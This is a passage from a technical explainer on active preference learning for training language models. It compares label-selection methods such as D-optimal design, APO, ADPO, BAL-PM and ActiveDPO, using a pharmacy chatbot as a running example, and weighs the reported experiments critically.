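If we plot one weight on each axis, the plausible weights form an ellipse. With 90 labels on warnings, the ellipse is long and narrow. Splitting the labels evenly turns it into a circle with 40 percent less area, and D-optimal design minimises this area. The even split also reduces the largest variance, which G-optimal design minimises, from 0.40 to 0.08.

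The two designs agree here because of a theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960. As *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) states it, a division of the budget that is optimal in one sense is also optimal in the other. The theorem assumes that the developer can divide the budget in any proportions. Its basic form has no p(1−p) factor, so it applies directly when all comparisons are equally close. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends the theorem from single comparisons to lists, where annotators rank several responses at once.

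The designs can differ when the questions that matter aren't the ones available for labelling. Shen, Sun and Ton prefer D-optimal design partly because the developer doesn't have to specify which predictions matter. A pharmacy chain may well want to specify them, and could apply the G-optimal criterion only to its questions about drug interactions, accepting more uncertainty about greetings. Kirsch and Gal describe a version of information gain with the same purpose. It counts only the information a label provides about predictions on chosen examples, which could come from a target set.

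Finding the best set of n comparisons is a hard combinatorial problem, as *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, so developers usually add one comparison at a time. Each addition multiplies the determinant by

$$1+p(1-p)\,z^{\top}M^{-1}z$$

This is the quantity inside the logarithm in Kirsch and Gal's approximation, so D-optimal design and information gain pick the same comparison when comparisons are chosen one at a time. In the 90–10 example, one more label on warnings raises the determinant by 1 percent, and one more on friendliness raises it by 10 percent. Building a batch by adding the best comparison at each step guarantees at least 63 percent of the information in the best possible batch.

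Scoring every comparison separately and taking the top ten has no such guarantee, because the ten may be near-duplicates. In the example, the first extra friendliness label raises the determinant by 10 percent, but the tenth by only 5 percent. Adding up separate scores would count 10 percent for each of the ten.

Shen, Sun and Ton plotted the comparisons that different rules choose when the true reward has two features and two peaks. The D-optimal rule spread its comparisons widely and often compared many points with a single anchor. A rule based only on ties chose pairs along lines of equal reward, while one based on the largest difference in score repeatedly compared the extremes with all the other points. Liu, Shi and Sun's method for matching annotators with comparisons also uses D-optimal design and includes each annotator's reliability in M.

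### Can random selection miss something important?

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, judge a method by the prompt where it does worst. A method's gap is the largest difference, over all prompts, between the true score of the best response and that of the response the trained model picks. They prove that choosing prompts at random can leave a gap that doesn't shrink as the developer buys more labels, as long as there are far fewer labels than prompts.

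An earlier version by Das and colleagues gives the simplest example. Imagine 10,000 prompts with two responses each, where the first response is always better. On 9,999 ordinary prompts the feature difference is (1, 0), and on one rare prompt it is (−½, √3/2). The true weights are

$$\theta^*=\alpha\left(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

so the margin is α/2 on every prompt. For the pharmacy, the first feature might be detail and the second urgency. More detail makes most answers better, but when a customer reports an overdose, the better answer is a short one that tells them to call an ambulance.

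A developer who labels 500 prompts at random will probably miss the rare one. Das and colleagues choose α so that annotators almost always pick the better response, so all 500 labels favour detail. Among weight vectors no longer than the true one, (α, 0) fits these labels best. It gives a margin of −α/2 on the rare prompt, so the model picks the wrong answer there. With these numbers, that happens at least 90 percent of the time. The gap is then about 9.2, the margin at which 9,999 in 10,000 annotators would agree.

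Their method, Active Preference Optimization (APO), picks the prompt and pair of responses whose predicted margin is most uncertain:

$$\max\ \sqrt{z^{\top}M^{-1}z}$$

APO adds a small constant to the diagonal of M so that the inverse exists before there are any labels. Its experiments used a simpler M without the factor p(1−p). That version would label the rare prompt first or second, because one ordinary label reduces the uncertainty about detail but not about urgency. Two correct labels, one of each kind, are then enough to recover the true weights, while 500 random labels usually fail to do so.

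APO also has a general guarantee. With T labels and d features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, its gap is at most

$$d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$$

where κ is 1 divided by the smallest value of p(1−p) that any comparison could have. If no comparison can be more one-sided than 99 to 1, κ is about 100 and its square root multiplies the bound by 10. Das and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a gap much below d/√T on every problem. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many labels, even with the best possible selection.

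The guarantee doesn't cover the example that makes random selection look so bad. That example requires nearly unanimous annotators, which raises κ to about 100 million. With κ that large, the bound guarantees a gap below 9.2 only after millions of labels, although APO needs just two.

Random selection also looks worse when judged by its worst mistake than by its average one. One wrong answer in 10,000 would hardly change a win rate, and a test set of 1,000 prompts would probably not include it. The worst case is the right concern for an overdose question, but for tone the chain would probably care more about the average, and the theorem has little bearing on that.

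Das and colleagues tested the simplified method on two old, small models. They first trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the labels. A reward model trained on the 5 percent of comparisons that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40 percent. The second test used Gemma-2B and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. In both tests, policies trained with APO's reward models beat those trained on random selections by about 60 to 40.

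The second test favours APO, because the researchers built a pool of 8,000 comparisons in which 4,500 were close decisions and only 1,000 were easy, and wrote that random selection was likely to do badly on it. Leaving out p(1−p) also means that the labels had no influence on which comparisons came next, so the method could have chosen them all before anyone labelled one. Its success therefore reflects the variety of the data more than any learning from earlier answers.

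### Does it matter where the uncertainty lies?

APO keeps collecting labels for a comparison while its margin is uncertain, even if the better response is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that this wastes labels when the aim is to rank responses correctly. They check whether the confidence interval for each margin, the range of values consistent with the data, includes zero. If it does, either response could be better. If the whole interval lies above zero, the first response is better, however wide the interval is.

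Suppose the pharmacy chain has three candidates for its next label:

| Comparison | Estimated margin | Confidence interval | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen with lisinopril | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Choice of greeting | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Antihistamines before driving | 0.8 | −0.7 to 2.3 | 0.7 |

APO would choose the first comparison, which has the widest interval. A rule that looks for ties would choose the greeting. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule chooses the comparison with the most remaining uncertainty, which is half the width of the interval minus the size of the estimated margin:

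$$\max_z\ \big(D(z)-|\hat\theta\cdot z|\big)$$

Here D(z) is the half-width and θ̂ is the current estimate of the weights. The rule selects the question about antihistamines because its interval would have to shrink most before the chain could tell which answer was better.

They also derive an ideal division of the whole budget. If λ gives each comparison's share of the labels and M(λ) is the resulting information per label, the best shares solve

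$$\min_\lambda\ \max_z\ \frac{\sqrt{z^{\top}M(\lambda)^{-1}z}}{|\theta^*\cdot z|}$$

The numerator is the G-optimal criterion. Dividing by the true margin means the developer should measure close decisions precisely and obvious ones roughly. The true margins are unknown, so the algorithm estimates them in rounds and stops trying to settle each comparison once its winner is clear.

The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a rule that reduces the widest interval. Zhao and Jun consider d comparisons that each depend on a different weight, where one weight is a small number ε and the rest are 1. To get every winner right, the widest-interval rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it measures every weight as precisely as the smallest one requires. The greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 weights and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and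 logarithms.

But half of those 200 labels go to a comparison on which annotators split 52.5 to 47.5, where choosing the wrong response would do almost no harm. Zhao and Jun count every wrong winner equally, so their objective can use many labels on greetings that hardly matter. Das and colleagues' gap considers only the best response to each prompt and ignores whether the model distinguishes the second-best from the third. A policy also learns from the size of the margin, and knowing only that the margin is between 1 and 5 leaves the probability that annotators prefer the winner anywhere between 73 and 99 percent.

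The round-by-round algorithm is guaranteed to find every winner with high probability. If annotators never agree more than 99 to 1, the main quantity in its label count is at most about 13 times the corresponding theoretical minimum. Zhao and Jun call this the first guarantee on label count that adapts to the problem's difficulty. Ji, He and Gu's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* had a related result, a limit on total loss during learning that tightens as the gap between responses grows.

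The guarantee is expensive to obtain. The usual formulas for confidence intervals require that earlier labels did not influence which comparisons the developer chose. Zhao and Jun's algorithm uses earlier labels to choose comparisons, so at the end it has annotators relabel all the comparisons from its main rounds and fits the final model to the new labels. This would nearly double the pharmacy's labeling bill.

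In the experiments, the greedy rule chose comparisons from Anthropic's data in batches of 50, and the researchers trained only the final layer of a reward model on features from Gemma 2. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule was more accurate than random selection, APO, D-optimal design and two other methods. D-optimal design started well but stopped improving, while searching for ties started slowly and nearly caught up. This fits the greedy formula, which combines the width that D-optimal design uses with the closeness to zero that searching for ties uses.

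The researchers then used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the chosen responses, and the greedy rule did better than all five alternatives under both. The advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

In a separate test on 100 artificial comparisons with 15 features, the round-by-round algorithm settled the winner of more comparisons than the other methods did, both after 10,048 labels and after 20,000. That is at least 100 labels per comparison, far more than a developer would buy. The rule that looks for ties did worst, because the 40 hard comparisons all shared one direction that the easy ones lacked. It used its labels on that direction and gathered little information about the rest.

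### Which assumptions fail for language models?

All of these guarantees assume that the developer knows the right features in advance. Das and colleagues argue that this is reasonable if training changes only the final layer of a reward model, but say that in practice developers need to train the earlier layers too. This changes the features, and therefore every z in the formulas, so a comparison that looked redundant earlier in training may become informative later. Das and colleagues extend APO to more general reward models, but the bound then depends on the model's complexity, and language models are very complex. *ActiveDPO* calls the assumption of a linear reward restrictive for the same reason.

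Missing features are a bigger danger than changing ones. If the features don't distinguish a correct dose from a wrong one, a reward model can have narrow confidence intervals for both answers and still choose badly. Every rule in this section will then favor other comparisons. Shen, Sun and Ton acknowledge that their approach depends on informative features, and suggest that the best features for generating text may not be the best for judging it.

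The theory also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. When half of the customers want short answers and half want thorough ones, the model treats the answers as tied, although every customer has a clear preference. Zhao and Jun assume that exact ties never occur, and their round-by-round algorithm might never finish on such a comparison. An efficient selection rule will also speed up the learning of any habit that annotators share, such as favouring longer answers.

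Preferences must also stay the same while the developer collects labels. Random inconsistency, like that in the memory study's repeated comparisons, mainly adds noise, but a steady change in taste makes old labels misleading. Training the policy can also make uncertainty estimates outdated. The pharmacy chain's spring estimates, for example, may describe mistakes that its assistant no longer makes.

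The chain can check for some of these failures by having pharmacists label a few hundred comparisons chosen at random. When the reward model gives one answer a 90 percent chance of winning, the pharmacists should choose that answer about nine times in ten. If they choose it only seven times in ten, the model is overconfident, and the chain shouldn't use the model's uncertainty to decide which labels to buy next.

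## How do the main selection algorithms work?

Most selection algorithms run the same loop and differ in how they score the candidates:

1. Draw a large set of prompts at random.
2. Have the current policy write two or more responses to each prompt.
3. Score the resulting comparisons with an acquisition rule, a formula for how useful each label should be.
4. Have annotators label the highest-scoring batch.
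5. Retrain on all the labels collected so far, then start again with the improved model.

The loop ends when the budget runs out. A pharmacy chain with a budget of 5,000 labels, collected in batches of 128, would run the loop about 39 times. Some methods skip step 2 and use a fixed pool of existing responses. Others get a label for every prompt they draw and choose only which two responses to compare.

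### Where do the uncertainty estimates come from?

Expected information gain is an average over all the reward models that fit the data so far. Nobody can train all of these models when each has billions of parameters, so every practical method uses a substitute.

One substitute is an ensemble of small reward heads on a shared network. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, froze a language model and trained ten heads on its output. Each head is a small neural network that turns the language model's final features into a score. The large network runs only once per response, so ten scores cost little more than one. This is a simple form of epistemic neural network, a model that takes an extra input z along with the prompt and response. Here z is the number of the head to use. One of their rules compares the two responses on which the heads' predictions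 vary most:

$$\max_{y_1,y_2}\ \mathrm{Var}_z\big[\sigma\big(r_z(x,y_1)-r_z(x,y_2)\big)\big]$$

Heads trained on the same labels can end up giving matching predictions for every response, even those unlike any in the data. To prevent this, Dwaracherla and colleagues kept each head's weights close to their random starting values. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used 100 heads and gave each one a second small network whose random weights never change. Training can cancel out the random network's effect where there are labels, but the heads' predictions still differ elsewhere. The heads and random networks together added less than 5 percent to the size of a model with 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses, and the variance rule selected one of the 120 possible pairs.

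The disagreement between heads seems to carry information. In the 2024 study, a single reward model predicted individual choices about as well as the ensemble, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several choices jointly. Joint prediction requires estimating what one label implies about another, and a selection rule needs the same estimate.

The variance rule did well early in that study but then fell behind double Thompson sampling, which picks a head at random, takes the response that head scores highest, and repeats the process with another head to get the second response. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the variance rule wastes labels on responses that earlier labels have already shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the result of 30,000 labels on ordinary pairs, though a larger language model simulated the annotators.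 Asghari and colleagues nevertheless returned to the variance rule in 2026. Their main result was also a tenfold reduction in labels, but their baseline collected all its responses from the original policy, so selection accounts for only part of the reduction.

An ensemble is a rough approximation to Bayesian inference, which would weight every possible reward model by its credibility. Another approximation needs less compute because it trains only one reward model and treats all layers before the last as fixed. The plausible weights for the last layer form a bell curve, whose spread is calculated from the Fisher information matrix M. This gives the developer an uncertainty estimate for every comparison without extra training, but the estimate ignores any uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

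The policy can also supply its own estimate. Its entropy on a prompt measures how spread out its possible responses are:

$$H(x)\approx-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x)$$

Here y₁ to y_N are the policy's responses to the prompt. Entropy needs no extra network, but it measures uncertainty about what to write rather than about what people prefer. A request for a birthday message has high entropy because there are many good ways to answer it. The formula also adds the log-probabilities of the words in a response, so prompts that call for long answers tend to score higher.

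A fourth source is the gradient of a response's score, which lists how much the score would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. Training on two comparisons with similar gradients would change the model in similar ways, so a comparison whose gradient is unlike those of the labelled data probably covers something new.

### Active Preference Learning

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, combined entropy with the policy's own view of which response is better. The policy that DPO trains implies a score for every response:

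$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The score is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model. The constant β sets how strongly DPO keeps the policy close to the reference model, and Muldrew and colleagues used 0.2.

Their method first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy. From these, it selects the comparisons with the largest implied margin:

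$$\max\ |\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)|$$

One algorithm selects the comparisons the policy is most certain about. This is meant to catch confident mistakes, because DPO makes its largest corrections when a label contradicts a confident prediction.

Each round requires generating many responses. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers drew 8,192 prompts and generated eight responses to each to estimate entropy. They kept 2,048 prompts, generated a pair of responses to each and had 128 pairs labelled. This took nearly 70,000 responses, while random selection would need only 256 for the same number of labels. After each batch, they retrained from the original weights, which takes more computing but makes it easier to isolate the effect of selection.

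The two models were small even for 2024, with about 800 million parameters each. A version of GPT-2 completed film reviews in a positive tone, and a Pythia model summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 both provided the labels and judged the results. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over nine runs. Reviews were compared with the original model's output, and Reddit summaries with ones written by humans.

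| Task | Labels | Random | Largest margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76 | 82 | 81 |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55 | 56 | 55 |
| Reddit summaries | 384 | 55 | 58 | 59 |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56 | 60 | 59 |

On film reviews, 512 labels chosen by entropy and margin did about as well as 768 random ones. Over the first 128 labels, selection had no clear advantage over random choice on either task. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implied score is zero and the margin cannot be used to rank the pairs. Entropy helped only sometimes, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone.

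Later tests were less favorable. *ActiveDPO*, a paper from ICLR 2026, found that the method worked well with Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection with Llama-2-7B. The paper suggests that as the policy improves, the large-margin comparisons the method selects are increasingly ones the policy already gets right, so labels on them teach it little. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gain in win rate over random selection with newer models, while each round took about 20 times as long.

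### Active queries

Ji and colleagues use the same implied margin in the opposite way. Their practical method, ADPO, asks for a human label only when the margin is small. Otherwise it assumes that the policy's prediction is correct and trains on that as if it were a label:

$$\text{label}=\begin{cases}\text{ask an annotator} & \text{if } |\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)|<\Gamma\\[2pt] \text{use the policy's prediction} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

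One version of the paper prints the inequality reversed, which contradicts its own text and results. The main experiment set the threshold Γ at 1.5, so the method sent a comparison to an annotator whenever the policy gave the more likely winner less than an 82 percent chance.

Suppose the pharmacy chain has four candidate comparisons and can afford to label two. In the first, training has raised the log-probability of one answer about ibuprofen by 9 and lowered that of the other by 6. With β = 0.2, the implied margin is 0.2 × (9 + 6) = 3.0. The other margins come from the same calculation.

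| Comparison | Implied margin | Predicted chance that the first answer wins | Largest-margin rule | Active queries (Γ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen with lisinopril | 3.0 | 95% | Buy a label | Use the prediction |
| Missed dose of an antibiotic | −2.0 | 12% | Buy a label | Use the prediction |
| Antihistamines before driving | 0.8 | 69% | Skip | Buy a label |
| Choice of greeting | 0.1 | 52% | Skip | Buy a label |

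The two rules select different comparisons, and which rule is better depends on how often the policy is confidently wrong. DPO multiplies each correction by the probability that the policy gave to the losing answer. For ibuprofen, this factor is 0.95 if the pharmacists contradict the policy and 0.05 if they agree with it. For the greeting, it is about 0.5 either way. On this measure, the ibuprofen label is worth more only if the policy is wrong more than half the time about comparisons like it. The size of the correction also depends on how different the two answers are, which this measure ignores. Muldrew and colleagues found many confident mistakes among the comparisons their rule selected, but active queries would work better for a policy that gets most of its confident predictions right.

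Neither rule accounts for whether a label would reduce uncertainty. If customers are evenly split on greetings, ADPO will keep requesting labels on them however many the chain buys. Ji and colleagues' theoretical algorithm avoids this by requesting a label only when the margin is still uncertain. They prove that it needs at most about d²/Δ² labels however many comparisons arrive, where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest gap in score between a best response and a worse one. The guarantee doesn't apply to ADPO, because ADPO uses the margin itself rather than the uncertainty about it.

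The ADPO experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters and a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. The table shows average scores on six standard benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness rather than human preferences.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO on everything | 62,000 | 58.66 |
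| ADPO without the policy's own labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO used about half the labels and scored slightly higher than full DPO. But stopping ordinary DPO early would have saved 42 percent of the labels and lowered the score by only 0.06 points, so most of the labels ADPO saved would have added very little. A version that simply discarded the comparisons the policy was confident about did slightly worse than ordinary DPO with fewer labels. ADPO's gain came from training on the policy's own predictions rather than from choosing better comparisons to label.

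The gain was also uneven. ADPO scored 45.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 41.4 for DPO stopped early. That difference accounts for more than the whole improvement in the average, and ADPO scored lower on school mathematics and general knowledge. With Γ at 1.0, ADPO used only 16,000 labels, and the mathematics score fell to 20.4, below the 27.9 the model had before any preference training. In the abstract listed for the ICML 2026 conference, Ji and colleagues say that ADPO matches DPO with about half the labels, a more modest claim than the 2024 version's.

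The experiment would also be awkward to repeat with real annotators. Its labels already existed, so training never had to wait for them. ADPO decides what to ask after every training step, and each step covered about 65 comparisons, so a team of pharmacists would have had to answer about 950 small requests one after another.

### Why buy labels in batches?

Ideally, a developer would buy one label, retrain and then choose the next. Most experiments instead buy between 32 and 1,000 labels at a time, because retraining after every label costs too much and several annotators need work at the same time. Buying 5,000 labels means training five times with batches of 1,000, or 100 times with batches of 50.

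Batching leads to redundant labels because the same model scores every comparison in a batch before any of the batch's labels are known. Suppose three customers have asked almost the same question about grapefruit and statins, and the reward model's margin for each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. Under the earlier approximation for information gain, each label appears to be worth 0.50 bits. But once the chain has bought the first, the second is worth 0.29 bits, and the third is then worth 0.21. A question about sunscreen with a variance of 3 is worth 0.40 bits, so it should come second, but a rule that scores each comparison separately puts it last.

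One simple remedy is to choose the batch at random, with higher-scoring comparisons more likely to be picked. Another is to fix the prompts in advance and take one pair from each, as Asghari and colleagues do with their batches of 64. This rules out repeated prompts but also prevents the algorithm from choosing better ones.

Smaller batches reduce the problem but require more training. Shen, Sun and Ton tried batches of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels and found that D-optimal design, which selects the set of comparisons that most reduces overall uncertainty, did better with smaller batches. The other rules showed no clear trend. Their reward model was a small network on top of stored features, so retraining it on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes. When retraining is that fast, the practical limit on batch size is how quickly annotators can return labels.

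### BAL-PM

Melo and colleagues designed BAL-PM to stop a batch filling up with near-duplicates. It adds a second term to the usual measure of uncertainty:

$$\max\ \ U(x,y_1,y_2)+\gamma\,H\big(X_{\text{labelled}}\cup\{x\}\big)$$

U is the expected information gain, estimated from the disagreement in an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. H is an entropy that measures how widely the labelled prompts would be spread if prompt x were added, and γ sets the balance between U and H. Muldrew and colleagues instead use the entropy of the possible responses to a single prompt.

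The language model turns each prompt into a list of d numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. Dropping everything that is the same for all candidates, the second term becomes

$$\log D(x)-\frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)$$

D(x) is twice the distance from the prompt to one of its nearest neighbours in the whole dataset, labelled or not, so it is large for unusual prompts. n(x) is the number of labelled prompts in the immediate neighbourhood. The function ψ behaves roughly like a logarithm, so the score drops as more prompts in the neighbourhood are labelled.

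The method builds a batch one comparison at a time. After each choice, it raises n(x) for the nearby prompts and picks the comparison with the next highest score. This requires no labels or retraining, because the distances never change and the uncertainty scores stay fixed until the batch is complete. The language model needs a lot of compute, but it processes the pool only once, at the start.

On real human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, BAL-PM needed 33 percent fewer labels than random selection to reach the same quality of prediction. When the researchers tested the same reward models on summaries of news articles, the reduction was 68 percent. Selecting by uncertainty alone didn't reduce the number of labels needed on Reddit, as an earlier study had also found, though it did help on news. Using language models with 70 billion and 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion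 improved the predictions, but the reduction on Reddit stayed at 31 to 33 percent.

When prompts were selected by uncertainty alone, only about 70 percent of those in each batch were distinct. BAL-PM's batches contained almost no repeats until new prompts began to run out. BAL-PM also did better than several variants that add randomness to the selection.

Repeated prompts were unusually likely in this pool, which held about 93,000 comparisons but only around 14,000 distinct prompts, or nearly seven comparisons per prompt. A developer with one comparison per prompt would have fewer exact repeats to avoid and might save less. The pharmacy's logs would fall somewhere in between, since customers ask the same things in different words.

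Melo and colleagues measured how well the reward models predicted preferences but did not train a policy, so the savings might not carry over to an assistant's answers. They also warn that nonsensical prompts can look valuable if they are scattered far from everything else. The chain would need to remove garbled messages from its logs first, or it could pay pharmacists to compare replies to them. *ActiveDPO* objects instead that a frozen model's uncertainty doesn't reflect what the policy in training still needs to learn.

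### D-optimal design on a reward model's last layer

D-optimal design favors diverse comparisons without the separate diversity term that BAL-PM uses, because each further comparison of the same kind raises the determinant of M by a smaller percentage. Shen, Sun and Ton apply D-optimal design to the last layer of a neural reward model. The earlier layers supply the features, which the method treats as fixed while it chooses a batch. Once the labels arrive, it retrains all the layers, which gives new features for the next round.

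Adding comparisons one at a time would mean going back over thousands of candidates after every choice, so the researchers use a shortcut. They imagine labelling the whole pool and ask how quickly the determinant would shrink if a given comparison counted slightly less. The answer is proportional to

$$\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\;z^{\top}M_{\text{pool}}^{-1}\,z$$

where z is the difference between the two responses' features, p̂ is the predicted chance that the first response wins and M_pool is the information matrix for the entire pool. The method keeps the comparisons with the highest values. One calculation ranks the whole pool, fast enough to choose comparisons while a user waits. However, a question that appears in the pool a hundred times scores low every time, because the other 99 copies seem to cover it. The rule could then select none of them, although the chain's customers ask it every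 day.

The researchers compared eight methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using responses from three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs (45 per prompt), and each method chose from a random 20,000 of them. An existing reward model supplied the labels. D-optimal design, whether or not it accounted for labels from earlier rounds, ranked new responses most accurately and varied least from run to run. It beat both a rule that looks for ties and the largest-margin rule from Active Preference Learning. The paper doesn't give a single figure for the labels saved. In Zhao and Jun's later test, D-optimal design again did well at first but then stopped improving.

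The researchers also tried comparisons across prompts. The annotator sees two questions, each with an answer, and decides which question was answered better. This gives the selection rule millions of possible pairs to choose from, and the features of the two answers in each pair differ more than those of two answers to the same question. In most cases, every method learned faster this way, and the rule that looks for ties improved the most.

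It is unclear whether people could compare answers to different prompts well. The annotator in the experiment was a reward model, which scores every answer on one scale. A pharmacist might struggle to say whether an answer about sunscreen is better than one about insulin, and more label noise could cancel out the gain. Ordinary DPO also couldn't use these labels, because its implied score leaves out a term that depends on the prompt, and this term cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt.

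### ActiveDPO

D-optimal design needs a reward model to supply its features. *ActiveDPO* uses the gradients of the policy's own implied scores instead:

$$\max\ \sqrt{g^{\top}V^{-1}g},\qquad g=\nabla\hat r(x,y_1)-\nabla\hat r(x,y_2)$$

V adds up the outer products ggᵀ for the comparisons already selected. Das and colleagues' Active Preference Optimization (APO), which chooses the comparison with the most uncertain margin, uses the same formula but with fixed features instead of gradients. Using gradients means the reward does not have to be a weighted sum of features that the developer knows in advance. The theory behind the gradient version strictly covers only very wide, fully connected neural networks, although the researchers argue that it extends to language models.

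A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so the method shrinks it in two stages. First, it calculates gradients only for LoRA weights, a small set of added parameters equal to 1 or 2 percent of the model. It then compresses these gradients to 8,192 numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. Compressing further made the results worse, and keeping more numbers didn't improve them. The method still has to run the policy forwards and backwards on every candidate, whereas the largest-margin rule only needs the forward run.

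The method also rescales every gradient to the same size, because the length of a response affects the size of its gradient. The paper contradicts itself on whether selection without rescaling would favour long or short responses. Rescaling clearly helped on long answers to questions and made little difference on summaries, which are all similar in length.

In each round, the researchers drew 1,000 prompts and had the policy write three responses to each, which made 3,000 candidate comparisons. The method selected 50 of them, updating V after each choice so that the next would differ from those already chosen. Unlike D-optimal design, the rule has no factor for how close the decision is, so it can use labels on unusual comparisons with obvious winners.

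The ActiveDPO experiments used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions. With the same number of labels, policies trained on ActiveDPO's selections generally earned higher average rewards than policies trained on data chosen at random, by APO or by Active Preference Learning. In at least one case, the methods' rewards were nearly equal by the last round. The paper doesn't report how many labels ActiveDPO saves. A reward model both supplied the labels and scored the results, and the scoring used only 100 prompts per task. APO was also at a disadvantage because it chose from the original responses, while the other methods chose from new ones written by the policy.

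In another experiment in the paper, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of examples and then trained both versions on the same three preference datasets. The same dataset produced the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. Labels that ActiveDPO selects for the pharmacy chain's current assistant may therefore be a poor choice for its next one.

Training the policy without a separate reward model may also hurt performance. Asghari and colleagues tried several ways to do this, citing ActiveDPO and active queries as promising examples. Their best attempt improved on training with a fixed dataset, but it wasn't competitive with a version that kept a reward model and updated it after every batch, even when that version chose its pairs at random.

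## Should the two responses be close in quality or far apart?

Active queries spend the labeling budget on comparisons with small margins, while Active Preference Learning spends it on large ones. More broadly, some researchers want annotators to compare responses of nearly equal quality, while others want them to compare a good response with a clearly worse one. For the question about ibuprofen and lisinopril, a close pair might be two careful answers that explain the risk in different words, and a distant pair might be one of those answers and "Yes, that's fine."

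The argument for close pairs is that their labels are hard to predict. In the Fisher calculation, ties are the most informative comparisons, and Zhao and Jun's rule also gives priority to pairs whose winner is still uncertain.

The argument for distant pairs is that their labels more consistently push the policy towards the better response. DPO pushes the policy towards whichever response the annotator picked. If annotators pick the better response 55 percent of the time, 55 of every 100 labels push the right way and 45 the wrong way, for a net gain of 10. If they pick it 95 percent of the time, the net gain is 90. This calculation and the Fisher information one are both correct, but they measure different things. Fisher information measures how precisely the labels let us estimate the size of a margin, while the net gain measures how consistently they favour the better response.

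### What is the evidence for close pairs?

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, finishing with a round of DPO, and had it write eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. From the 28 possible pairs for each prompt, they chose the pair with the smallest implicit margin, the pair with the largest, or a random pair. A reward model called PairRM labeled the chosen pairs instead of people.

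Training on the pairs with the smallest margins gave the best win rates, followed by random pairs and then pairs with the largest margins. The order was the same when the researchers fixed one random pair per prompt and chose which prompts to label. Training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins worked better than training on all 20,000.

The advantage of small-margin pairs grew over three rounds. With 5,000 labels per round, randomly selected pairs improved the policy for a round or two and then made it worse, while small-margin pairs improved it in all three rounds. Those 15,000 small-margin labels also produced better results than 30,000 collected in a single round.

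Yang and colleagues then asked whether to spend more of the budget early or late. They split 30,000 prompts across three rounds in different ways and measured win rates, in percent, against GPT-4's answers:

| Prompts in each round | Judged by PairRM | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.06 | 12.05 |
| 10,000 every round | 19.57 | 13.11 |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.41 | 13.49 |

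They recommend spending more in the early rounds, because a better policy then generates better responses for the later ones. The evidence is weak, because one judge slightly preferred equal spending and the largest gap in the last column is only about 12 of the test's 805 prompts.

Simulated labels also make close pairs look more useful than they would be with human labels, because PairRM always picks the same response from the same pair, whereas people often disagree about near ties. The experiment also treated every label as equally expensive, although a pharmacist may need longer to choose between two good answers than to reject a bad one.

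### Can a policy learn from two weak responses?

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for pairs that are far apart in quality. It proposes that preference training on two responses can improve a policy that already writes better responses than both, because the policy can learn from the difference in quality between them. Imitating the winning response would at best leave such a policy unchanged.

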